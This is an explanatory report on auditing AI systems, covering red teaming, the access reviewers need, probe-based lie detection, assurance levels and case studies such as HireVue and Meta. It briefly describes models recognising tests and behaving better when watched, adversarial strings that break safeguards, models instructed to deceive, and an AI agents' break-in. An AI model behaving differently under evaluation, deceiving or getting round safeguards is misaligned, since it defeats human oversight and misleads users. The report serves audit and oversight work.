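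Some models can also recognise a test. In 2024, testers asked Anthropic's Claude 3 to find a sentence they had hidden in a long, unrelated text. It suggested that someone might have put the sentence there to see whether it was paying attention. Models have become better at noticing tests since then. If a model behaves more carefully when it detects a test, it will do better in the test than with real users. Reviewers can make their questions look more like ordinary use, study records of real conversations and continue monitoring the model after launch. Access to the model's internal workings may also help.

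### Red teaming and when to stop

A benchmark covers questions users are likely to ask, while a red team looks for ways to make the system fail. ORCAA recommends that the red team test at least every red cell in the Ethical Matrix. For Tessa, a tester might pretend to be a teenager who wants to lose weight, mention an eating disorder only halfway through the conversation, or keep rephrasing a request the chatbot has refused. More technical testers might add strings of nonsense characters known to disrupt a model's safeguards. Reviewers can also use another language model to generate thousands of attempts.

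Red-teaming results depend heavily on who the testers are. People who have had an eating disorder may know coded terms for dangerous diets that an engineer would never try. ORCAA also warns that red teaming cannot cover risks that nobody has imagined. Testers who are free to explore may still find some of these by chance, but a team that tests only the red cells will miss any risk the matrix omits.

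Reviewers also have no agreed standard for how much red teaming is enough. If Tessa gave harmful advice in 1% of conversations, testers would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none in 300 conversations. At that rate, if 70,000 users had one conversation each, about 700 would receive harmful advice. The 5% figure assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of real ones, but red teamers deliberately choose unusual ones, so the number of failures they find is a poor estimate of how often ordinary users will meet one.

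A sensible contract would set the minimum effort in advance, including which harms to test, how many hours to spend and what expertise the testers need. It would also extend the work if the testers were still finding new kinds of failure near the end. The report should describe that effort so readers can tell whether "no serious problems found" followed an afternoon of testing or a month of it.

These methods work best for a system with a narrow purpose. O'Neil considers ChatGPT and Facebook's news feed too broad to audit comprehensively, and suggests choosing specific combinations of people and harms, such as teenagers and disordered eating, and addressing them one at a time. On the *Scaling Laws* podcast, Frazier and O'Neil (2026) discussed how an audit can create a false sense of security, and O'Neil explained why a checklist cannot replace one. Sometimes a system behaves so inconsistently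 that no test can reliably estimate the risk. ORCAA thinks this may be a reason not to use AI for the task at all, but that the client's leaders must decide.

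## How much access does a reviewer need?

A red team can test a chatbot just by sending it messages. But to find out why it failed, or whether its developer already knew about the problem, reviewers may need to see the model's internal workings, read the developer's records or interview its staff. Developers are often reluctant to allow this, so access can be one of the hardest terms to negotiate.

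### The kinds of access

Most modern AI models are neural networks, which pass an input through a series of layers. Each layer uses settings learned in training, called weights, to turn the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations. A language model then gives each possible next word a probability and picks one. The table shows what a reviewer of an insurer's claims chatbot might learn from each part of this process and from related records and people.

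| Access to | What the reviewer gets | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Replies to questions of the reviewer's choice | How often the advice is wrong |
| Probabilities | How likely the model rated each possible word | Whether it came close to giving a dangerous answer |
| Activations and weights | The model's internal calculations | Whether it picks up a customer's nationality from their writing |
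| Training data | The text the model learned from | Whether it learned from out-of-date policies |
| Documents and code | Test results, designs and minutes | What the developer knew before launch |
| Logs | Records of real use and of changes | Whether customers get the version that the reviewer tested |
| Staff | Interviews | Whether anyone reads the complaints |

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) group reviewers' access into four types. Black-box access is limited to the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as probabilities. White-box access covers the whole model, which the reviewer can also train further. What they call "outside-the-box" access covers the data, documents and other context.

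Knowing how a system was built is not enough to predict its behaviour. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the same training data can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness, depending on the developer's other choices. But access to design details can reveal a bad decision early. Around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which unintentionally promoted emotional posts. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019. An auditor who had read the formula could have asked Facebook to justify that weighting, but one who saw only people's feeds would have struggled to discover it.

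### The argument over black-box access

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, the publicly known outside audits of the leading models had been black-box. They feared that black-box access would become the permanent standard, and gave several reasons why it was too weak.

The main reason to give reviewers more access is that nobody can try every possible input. With white-box access, a tester can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to adjust the input step by step until the model fails. This method is especially good at finding strings of nonsense characters that disrupt a chatbot's safeguards, which a person would almost never type by chance. A tester can also train the model a little further on a few harmful examples. If it then gives instructions it used to refuse, the safeguards had hidden a dangerous ability without removing it.

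White-box access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. Reading a thousand replies might turn up no examples, but the next reply could be different. Showing that the model's activations contain no trace of the user's politics would be much stronger evidence, although methods for doing this are still imperfect.

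*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit. Testing outputs is like crash-testing a car: it shows how the finished product behaves, whatever its designers intended. Black-box tests also work on products with different designs, require less expertise and reveal fewer secrets. However, the paper acknowledges that they can't show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both recommend testing outputs and differ mainly on how often auditors need more access.

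Some legally required audits don't meet that minimum. New York City's bias audits normally rely on past applications, so the auditor may never submit its own CV and test whether changing only the name changes the result.

The case for deeper access has become stronger since 2024 because models have become better at recognising tests. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, reviewers might run more black-box tests and see more good behaviour without learning any more about how it behaves otherwise. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates frontier models, argues that outside evaluators need white-box access partly for this reason.

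### Secrecy and privacy

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit reviewers' access. Anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards, and a competitor could learn a lot from the developer's training methods. Training data and chat logs may contain personal information. Some laws restrict what auditors can see. California's consumer privacy law, for example, does not require businesses to reveal trade secrets in their risk assessments.

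Black-box access carries some of these risks too. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* notes that people have used ordinary queries to recover training data and work out features of a model's design. Companies also have less respectable reasons to refuse. Casper and colleagues suggest that deeper access could reveal poor performance or careless risk management and expose a company to legal claims. They also criticise Google for telling the EU in 2021, without evidence, that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code.

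Developers can let reviewers see more of a model without giving them a copy. They can run a reviewer's analyses on their own servers, or invite the reviewer into a secure room, much as nuclear inspectors work on site. Contracts can penalise leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Remote access is still hard to secure, because a reviewer who requests enough internal calculations might be able to reconstruct the model's weights.

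A newer approach protects both sides. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial of "double-blind" evaluations. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes them as using cryptographically secure environments. In general, such an environment, often called a secure enclave, is a sealed part of a computer where the reviewer's questions are run on the developer's model and neither side can copy the other's material. This also keeps the questions out of future training data. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes AVERI, the auditing non-profit, describing the enclave as a "middle ground between 'share everything' and 'share nothing'". According to Brundage and colleagues, an earlier enclave system tried by Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute was, as of January, still limited to small models not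 in commercial use.

An enclave would help a reviewer test a model, but the reviewer would still need to read documents and talk to staff. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information and little time. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

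### An experiment on what access buys

Until recently, this debate relied mostly on examples and general reasoning. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho tried to measure the value of access. Sarah Cen also co-wrote the 2024 defence of black-box access as a minimum.

The team simulated auditors by training small neural networks, called probes, to do three auditing tasks. It varied three resources:

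- **Access.** The probe saw only the model's output at first, then its raw score or word probabilities, and then its hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output.
- **Data.** The probe had more or fewer of the model's responses to work with.
- **Computing power.** The probe itself was larger or smaller.

The researchers ran each combination 64 times, so they could see whether extra data or computing power could make up for limited access.

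#### Estimating a fairness gap

The first task was to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The team trained 1,650 small models on artificial data, designing some to have large gaps and others small ones. Each probe estimate used between 4 and 100 responses.

For all but the smallest probes, more data reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, so an estimate of a gap in pass rates would typically be 4 to 10 percentage points closer to the truth. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

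This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference in outputs. An auditor who counts passes has to allow for random variation, which a z-test does. If two equally large groups each pass about half the time, chance typically shifts the measured gap by about 10 percentage points with 100 applicants total, and by one point with 10,000. Looking inside the model doesn't add any applicants, so someone auditing a hiring tool for bias should usually ask for more records before asking for the weights.

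#### Detecting falsified answers

In the second task, a dishonest developer answered some of the auditor's queries with the model's response to a different input. A vendor could do this by returning the score of a similar but successful CV whenever an auditor submitted one that the tool would reject. The team used 1,500 small models and chose each substitute to be hard to spot.

The score for this task, called AUROC, is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5.

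Probes given only the outputs scored about 0.50, however much data or computing power they had, because a "pass" looks the same whichever CV earned it. Averaged over the different amounts of data and computing power, access to the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the first hidden layer 0.05 and the middle layer almost nothing. Together these gains bring the average to only about 0.7, so even an auditor with access to every layer would often be fooled. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model.

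#### Detecting lies

For the third task, the team used four real language models from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with between 24 and 72 billion weights. A user asked each model whether a statement was true, and a hidden instruction told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. The team gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instruction.

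| What the probe had | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

A score of 0.90 means that the probe would pick out the lie from a pair of replies, one honest and one not, nine times out of ten. With access to one hidden layer, a probe did slightly better using a thirtieth of the data. Each deeper layer then added 0.01 or less. If this held for real audits, a developer might be able to satisfy an auditor without giving access to the whole model. But the pattern varied between models. Mistral's deeper layers kept helping, and extra data could make up for hiding them.

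The team then tried the probes on kinds of lies that were not in the training data, such as a model denying that it knew something when a user had stated a harmful purpose. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, which means the probe would wrongly choose the honest reply about a third of the time. On one kind of lie, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. More data often made the results slightly worse, and more access sometimes did too. The probes may have learned to recognise the hidden instruction to deceive, which would be absent when a model lied for another reason.

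#### What the simulations leave out

The models in the first two tasks took only five inputs each, far fewer than a real hiring tool would use. In all three tasks, the researchers knew the right answers and used them to train the probes. A real auditor does not have more than a thousand similar models with known fairness gaps to train probes on, or a large collection of confirmed lies from the model under review. The paper's main charts also show the best of the 64 runs at each setting, judged on the test data, and an auditor who didn't know the answers couldn't tell which run that was.

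The falsified answers were also fairly simple. The developer supplied real internal activity from the wrong input, but a more determined cheat might also invent the activity. The experiment did not test documents, logs, interviews or further training of the model, which make up much of what Casper and colleagues asked for. It does show that the usefulness of access depends on the auditor's question, and that a law requiring the same access for every audit would probably give some auditors too much and others too little.

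### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a different way to set access. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) base it on how confident people need to be in an audit of a frontier AI company. Each level adds to the access of the one before.

| Level | Duration | Access | Resistance to deception | A conclusion it could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs and probabilities from several versions, with safety filters on and off; selected documents and key staff | Very little: takes most company statements on trust | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
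| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some internals; samples of logs and training data; decision records; staff from several departments | Can catch carelessness and selective reporting, but not a sustained cover-up | The company's test results hold up, and it followed its own rules for this launch |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; any system, decision or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | Can catch most concealment, unless someone has compromised the monitoring | The company has not secretly trained a model above an agreed size |
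| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all hardware; surprise inspections; several independent teams | Designed to catch a well-funded company that is actively trying to cheat | The company has kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

The levels differ mainly in what the auditor has to take on trust. At AAL-1, the company could let the auditor test one model and release another. At AAL-2, the auditor checks that the two match. At AAL-3, the auditor also compares records of the company's total computing use with the projects it has declared, since a large gap could mean a hidden training run. At AAL-4, the auditor has to consider whether someone has tampered with the chips that produce those records.

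Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment. AAL-4 is meant for situations such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

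The levels should make it harder for a company to present three weeks of black-box testing as a full audit. They also show why a review's thoroughness depends on more than access. An embedded assessor with nearly the access of an employee, but only a few weeks and a narrow brief, would fall well short of AAL-3. However, nobody has tested whether audits at each level catch the problems they are supposed to catch. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, and stand to gain work if companies adopt the higher levels.

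### Does more access mean better evidence?

After the leading AI companies promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators more access, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discussed how to make the results useful. The title rightly distinguishes access from evidence, since a reviewer could read every document in a company and still have no reliable way to answer the question that matters.

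This is a particular problem for the most serious risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" may be premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Apollo Research would respond by looking inside the model. The lie-detection results suggest some caution, since a probe that looked nearly perfect on familiar lies failed badly on others. An auditor who has full access to a model but relies on a misleading probe could be as wrong as a black-box tester while being more confident.

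Even a good test can't support every claim. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, recommend checking whether what someone claims matches what they tested. Their example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often use to support inflated claims about how well AI can reason. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, similarly treats safety evaluations as scientific experiments, whose results need careful interpretation.

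None of this justifies denying reviewers access. In the falsified-answer task, no amount of skill or data could make up for seeing only the outputs. Casper and colleagues describe deeper access as necessary but not sufficient for a rigorous audit. More access improves the evidence when it reveals something relevant that the reviewer couldn't otherwise see and the reviewer has a sound method for interpreting it.

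It is better to negotiate access one claim at a time. If the vendor of a CV-scoring tool says that names don't affect the scores, a reviewer can test this with only black-box access, by submitting identical CVs under different names. If the vendor says that it fixed a bias before launch, the reviewer needs both versions of the tool, the dated test results and a conversation with whoever ran the tests. Access to the model's weights might not help with either claim.

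The final report should list the access that the reviewer asked for, received and was refused. For example, Goyal, Cen and Ho write that the investigators of a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face worked at OpenAI's offices but could not query the main model involved. When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors can when a client withholds its records.

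## How do findings become mitigations?

An employer that learns its hiring tool rejects too many older applicants still has to decide what to change, who should change it and how to tell whether the change worked. Reviewers can help by turning each finding into a recommendation that one person can carry out and another can check.

### What a usable recommendation contains

A usable recommendation has seven parts. The table fills them in for an invented finding about a CV-scoring tool.

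| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm | Suitable applicants over 50 miss the chance of an interview |
| Evidence | Over the past year, the tool passed 30% of 1,000 warehouse applicants over 50, and 60% of 3,000 younger ones |
| Priority | High: the gap is large, affects hundreds of people a year and may be unlawful |
| Proposed change | The vendor removes graduation dates from the model's inputs and retrains it. Until then, a recruiter reads every application that the tool would reject |
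| Owner | The vendor's head of product for the model, and the employer's head of recruitment for the reading |
| Deadline | Three months for the model, one week for the reading |
| Test of completion | On new applications, the pass rate for people over 50 is at least four-fifths of the rate for younger people |

The test of completion is easy to get wrong. "Retrain the model" would be a poor test, because the vendor could do it without narrowing the gap. Even the test in the table is flawed, because the vendor could meet it by cutting the younger applicants' pass rate to 37% without passing any more applicants over 50. A better test would also require the older applicants' pass rate to rise.

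A reviewer usually can't fill in every row alone. ORCAA writes in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that an auditor should locate and measure problems, while experts try to solve them. The client therefore has to name the owner and set the deadline, which it may not want to do.

Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and the final report in July 2020 was scathing. But it contained no concrete commitments from the company, according to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*. The president of Color of Change, a civil rights group, called the recommendations "a road map without a vehicle" unless Facebook acted on them. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, promised to adopt more, but not all, of the auditors' proposals.

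The company, by then called Meta, accepted much firmer terms in 2022 to settle a government lawsuit over housing advertisements. The government alleged that Meta's software showed these ads to an audience with a different mix of sexes and races than the audience the advertiser had targeted. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, Meta had to build a system to reduce this difference, which the settlement calls variance. If women made up 50% of the targeted audience but received 60% of an ad's showings, the variance would be 10%. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep variance by sex to 10% or less for 91.7% of housing ads, and variance by estimated race to 10% or less for 81.0%. An outside firm, Guidehouse, would check the figures, and a court would oversee the agreement until June 2026.

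### The kinds of mitigation

Most recommendations propose one or more of five things:

- Change the model. HireVue stopped building facial movements into its new interview-scoring models.
- Change the process around it. British police require a trained operator and an investigating officer to examine every match that their facial recognition software suggests.
- Restrict the use. If HireVue's bias tests on an assessment are inconclusive, it advises customers not to reject anyone on the strength of the scores.
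- Monitor. Meta reports the audiences of its housing ads to Guidehouse every four months.
- Withdraw the system. Meta stopped using a tool called Special Ad Audience, which found people who resembled an existing group of users, to deliver housing ads.

The police software shows how hard it can be to choose between them. It compares a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV, with about 19 million photographs of people in custody. The National Physical Laboratory, a British measurement institute, tested it for the government. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered forces to raise the confidence threshold, the score a photograph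 needs to count as a possible match. This greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

The fall in matches was not enough to justify the reversal, because the count of leads included wrong matches. The police also needed to know how many correct identifications they had lost and how many innocent people they had spared.

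That left the human checks as the main safeguard. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) describes the official response when the government published the tests in December 2025. The police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office bought a new algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The inspectors reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's coverage, they still found bias in the algorithm. They also found that some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and that they needed other evidence before acting on it. For two years, the police had relied on a safeguard that depended partly on people who did not know the rule. Keeping the higher threshold until the new algorithm was ready would probably have protected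 innocent people better, though it would have hindered investigations somewhat.

### ORCAA's audit of HireVue

HireVue's audit is unusual because anyone who accepted its legal terms could read what the auditor recommended and what the company said it had done. ORCAA conducted the audit in April and May 2020 and reported on it in the eight-page *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020).

The audit covered HireVue's pre-built assessments for people at the start of their careers, including students. Candidates answered interview questions on a webcam and played psychometric games. Algorithms then scored them on eight competencies, such as communication and adaptability. In the use case that ORCAA examined, the highest-ranked candidates went on to an interview in person, the employer rejected the lowest-ranked, and a human reviewer considered the rest. The work had four steps:

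1. Preparation. ORCAA and HireVue defined the use case, and ORCAA read HireVue's documents.
2. Stakeholder discussions. ORCAA asked people how the algorithm could fail and what that would mean for them. Inside HireVue, it interviewed the data science, workplace psychology, legal and product teams. Outside, it interviewed Integrate Advisors on behalf of neuro-atypical candidates, Jopwell and re:work on behalf of minority candidates, a HireVue customer, and a researcher in AI fairness.
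3. The Ethical Matrix. ORCAA and HireVue entered the stakeholders and their concerns in ORCAA's table of who could be harmed and how, and picked out the most pressing.
4. Planning. ORCAA met HireVue's specialists, reviewed how they built and tested their models, and drew up a list of tasks for each priority.

HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told The Markup that ORCAA also interviewed job candidates, but the report names only organisations that represent them. Zuloaga said HireVue had not limited ORCAA's access, but ORCAA did not examine the code or the training data, so its conclusions about bias depended heavily on HireVue's own testing.

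This raised four concerns. The first was bias in the scores. HireVue already checked each model's adverse impact ratio for sex, race, ethnicity and age, but had not finished studying the effect of accents. The second was whether the assessments worked for everyone, including people with speech disorders or little experience of apps. The third was that some groups might be more likely to avoid the assessment or abandon it halfway, which no test of the finished scores would reveal. The fourth was that candidates might not understand how the software would judge them.

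For each concern, the report has a table of remediation steps. These are the totals:

| Concern | Done or begun before the audit | Done since | In progress | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in scores | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Working for all candidates | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Opting out | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Preparing candidates | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **6** | **4** | **5** | **5** |

None of the six steps in the first column can be credited to the audit. HireVue had completed five of them before the audit. It had also begun the sixth, removing facial features from its models, and was extending this to older models as each came up for annual review. In the seven months after the audit, HireVue finished four steps: it changed how it handled short answers, made its models less sensitive to the choice between synonyms, gave clearer instructions and arranged free practice for students. Several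 of the unfinished steps were research, such as a survey of jobseekers, and one was an academic paper about HireVue's methods.

The tables give each step an explanation and a status, but no owner, deadline or test of completion. Some entries are also hard to interpret. The report describes new instructions that "now" encourage candidates to ask about alternatives, yet lists them as planned. It lists the student partnerships as complete, although one of the two was still "upcoming". ORCAA acknowledges that it accepted HireVue's assurances about the status of the steps and did not check them.

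The accent study was one of the unfinished steps. HR Dive reports that in March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado filed a complaint alleging that HireVue's video interview platform performed worse for deaf and non-white speakers. It concerned an employee of the software company Intuit who had missed a promotion. HireVue replied that Intuit had not used its AI assessment, and both companies called the complaint meritless. The complaint is not evidence about the models that ORCAA audited, but it shows why the accent study needed a deadline.

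### One finding and its fix

Some recordings contain too little for an algorithm to score, perhaps because the candidate is inaudible or says almost nothing. HireVue had been sending these to a person to score because it worried that scoring them by algorithm could disadvantage some groups. About 5% of videos went to a human reviewer.

The audit prompted HireVue to compare how often candidates from different ethnic groups went to human review, and HireVue found that the rates differed. A key reason was that minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue checked that its training data contained enough short answers for the algorithm to score them accurately, and then let it do so. This closed the gap.

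Candidates, however, care more about getting the job than about who scores their answers, and the report gives no figures on how the change affected their chances. The change closes the gap in human review whether it helps or hurts them. Suppose 1,000 minority and 1,000 white candidates apply, and 80 of the minority candidates and 40 of the white candidates give very short answers. If human reviewers would pass 30% of these people and the algorithm passes only 10%, 16 fewer minority candidates and eight fewer white candidates get interviews. If the algorithm passes more of them than human reviewers would, more minority candidates than white candidates gain interviews.

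Little may change on average, because HireVue's models predict the scores that trained human reviewers would give, and ORCAA concluded that they did this accurately. But a person might notice that a candidate had misunderstood the question. Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, also reported that the system had difficulty scoring short answers. HireVue was considering another fix, having the software respond to a short answer with a question such as "Could you say more?" That looks more useful, because it gives the candidate a second chance to answer.

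Meta's housing ads provide evidence that a fix can meet its target without helping the people it is for. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran pairs of identical ads, one with Meta's new system and one without. The system reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. Meta's settlement is based on how often an ad appears, so the company could improve its figures by showing an ad repeatedly to the same users. It could also show the ad less to the group that had been seeing it most, which would leave nobody better off.

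Guidehouse was unlikely to notice any of this because it recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied, ran no test ads and received no information on costs. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting an ad's budget, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system. The higher cost therefore came from Meta's design and was not necessary to reduce discrimination.

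### The dispute over HireVue's publicity

In its 12 January press release, HireVue (2021) quoted ORCAA as finding that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised" on fairness and bias. ORCAA had written "The assessments", in a report about pre-built assessments for early-career candidates. By replacing "The" with its own name, HireVue made the finding seem to cover all its products.

The press release said that ORCAA had audited an early-career assessment, but called it "a representative use case". ORCAA's report describes the use case as "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging case because it would teach them more. The report also says that the audit left out custom assessments, which predict outcomes such as a candidate's future sales. The press release does not mention this. *Industry leadership* (Zuloaga,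 2021), a blog post published the same day, added ORCAA's statement that it found no "operational risks with respect to clients using them". The clients are employers, so the statement was not a promise to candidates.

Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, made the main criticism in a Fast Company article that Low (2021) reposted as *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*. Engler had read the report and thought HireVue was misrepresenting it. He thought the audit had not examined the products that critics had objected to, those that analysed faces or predicted performance at work. He said HireVue's terms prevented him from quoting the passages that would prove his point.

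HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, rejected the charge in VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* and said he was proud of the result. Zuloaga told The Markup that the chosen use case overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates took. This may be true, but readers of the press release had no way to check it. It also does not explain why HireVue used a word that its auditor had expressly avoided. ORCAA's chief strategist, Jacob Appel, told VentureBeat that any problem with how HireVue released the results reflected the lack of legal standards for audits.

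Critics call this audit-washing: using a narrow or weak audit as proof that a system is safe in general. The German Marshall Fund cites HireVue as an example, along with a privacy assessment that Google submitted to US regulators. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against Google in several cases during the period it covered.

A narrow audit is not in itself audit-washing. ORCAA stated the limits of its work clearly, and the problem arose when HireVue summarised it. But ORCAA could have made its finding harder to misuse by stating the scope in the same sentence, for example, "HireVue's pre-built assessments for early-career candidates work as advertised."

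### Retesting and monitoring

After a client makes a change, someone should repeat the test that revealed the problem, using new data. They should also check whether the change may have caused harm elsewhere, as HireVue could have done by comparing interview rates before and after its fix for short answers. One successful retest isn't enough for a system that stays in use. Andrew Burt, of the auditing firm bnh.ai, told VentureBeat that data and models change over time and that companies often put the same model to new uses. Retests should therefore take place on a regular schedule and after events such as a new model version or a new type of job.

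The client should decide in advance which results will trigger action. HireVue's own rules for adverse impact, which ORCAA's report sets out, are a good example:

| Result of the bias test | HireVue's response |
|---|---|
| No evidence of adverse impact | Release the assessment |
| Inconclusive or partial evidence | Advise customers not to reject anyone with it, and monitor it, adjust it or gather more data |
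| A gap that is both large and statistically significant | Do not release it |

Suppose a model passes 75% of men and 55% of women, so the women's pass rate is 0.73 times the men's. With 200 people of each sex, HireVue would not release the model. With 20 of each, the result would be inconclusive, because HireVue wants at least 50 people in each group and 400 overall. In that case, customers would receive advice that they would not have to follow.

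For use after launch, ORCAA helps clients build the cockpit that O'Neil recommends, with live measures and limits that prompt a response. Its slides for a legislative committee, the California State Assembly's *Algorithm Audits* (2025), distinguish between limits that give a warning and limits that require someone to intervene. An employer's cockpit for a hiring tool might look like this, with invented limits:

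| Measure | Warning | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse impact ratio for each type of job | Below 0.9: an analyst investigates | Below 0.8 for two months: the employer stops automatic rejections |
| Gap between groups in the share who abandon the assessment | 3 points: staff contact some who left | 6 points: the employer offers everyone another way to apply |
| Share of low scores that recruiters overrule | Below 1%: a manager checks that recruiters still read the applications | None for a month: a second recruiter reads a sample |
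| Model version | The vendor announces a change | The vendor makes a change without notice: the employer suspends the tool and repeats the bias test |

Separate warnings for investigation and intervention are useful because frequent checks produce false alarms. If an employer tests for a gap between groups every month at the usual 5% significance level, a fair tool has about a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year. An employer that suspended the tool after every failure would soon stop trusting the results, so it makes sense to investigate a single bad month and intervene if the gap persists.

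Limits can be absolute, like the four-fifths rule, or relative. ORCAA's example of a relative limit is a rule that requires companies to act if their gender pay gap is above the industry average. A relative limit is easier to set when nobody knows what level is achievable, but it becomes more lenient if the whole industry gets worse. Limits can also tighten over time, as Meta's did.

A client also has to decide who may change a limit. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that the Home Office adopted a minimum match score of 0.64 on the National Physical Laboratory's recommendation, but that police can lower it. Recruiters will also have a reason to want their limit relaxed, because automatic rejections saved them time. The employer should therefore give that decision to someone outside the recruitment team and require evidence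 that the gap has closed before relaxing the limit.

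## How do firms train client teams to run risk assessments themselves?

After an outside reviewer leaves, someone at the client still has to check that the system stays within its limits and decide when a change to it calls for a new assessment. Many organisations also have more AI systems than they can pay outsiders to review. A bank with 60 AI systems and a budget for five outside reviews a year would need 12 years to review them all once, and most would change in the meantime. According to the UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), a guide for public bodies, an AI system has no "final version" to check.

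A trained team inside the bank could assess the less dangerous systems itself and save the outside reviews for the rest. Kim and colleagues note that many organisations lack the capacity or resources to design their own method, so the team would probably need help to start.

### What the firms teach

ORCAA offers workshops and "bespoke training for audit and risk management teams". It promises to teach people "the craft of auditing" and how to think critically about AI and spot blind spots, but its services page gives no syllabus, length or price. Clients have to ask what their staff will be able to do after the training. ORCAA also sells help with designing cockpits and choosing AI products, and a newly trained team could practise on that work.

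On its page *Careful AI*, another consultancy offers three custom workshops. They include training in Consequence Scanning, an exercise in which a team lists the intended and unintended effects of a product. It also helps clients write AI policies, with prices starting at £9,000 plus VAT.

BABL AI's *AI & Algorithm Auditor Certificate Program Handbook* (2024) describes five courses, on AI techniques, risk assessment, governance, bias testing, and auditing. Each takes one or two weeks, and students need 70% to pass. The risk assessment course is closest to what a client team needs. It teaches students to describe the people and procedures around an algorithm, identify stakeholders, plan how to consult them, and choose what to measure.

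A sample exam case concerns a tool that ranks job applicants by how closely their CVs resemble the job description. Students have to name a group that the tool might disadvantage, the feature responsible and exactly how it would cause harm, then propose a test. Later, they divide the women's pass rate of 30% by the men's 40% to get a ratio of 0.75. In the next question, they learn that the company has only rankings, because nobody has used the tool to hire anyone yet, and have to work out what it must have assumed to calculate pass rates. The answer is that employers would select everyone above some cut-off. This is a good question because a student who had only memorised the formula would probably get it wrong.

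On its web page *AI and Algorithm Certificate Program*, BABL AI says it designed the program's courses for people who assess AI risks inside companies, among others. It also warns that the courses do not prepare anyone to audit without a more experienced auditor's supervision.

### The skills a team needs

A client team needs to know some statistics, but much of the work is asking good questions. The table lists six skills that training should cover.

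| Skill | A question to learn to ask | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a use case | Which decision could hurt someone most? | Assessing "the chatbot" as a whole |
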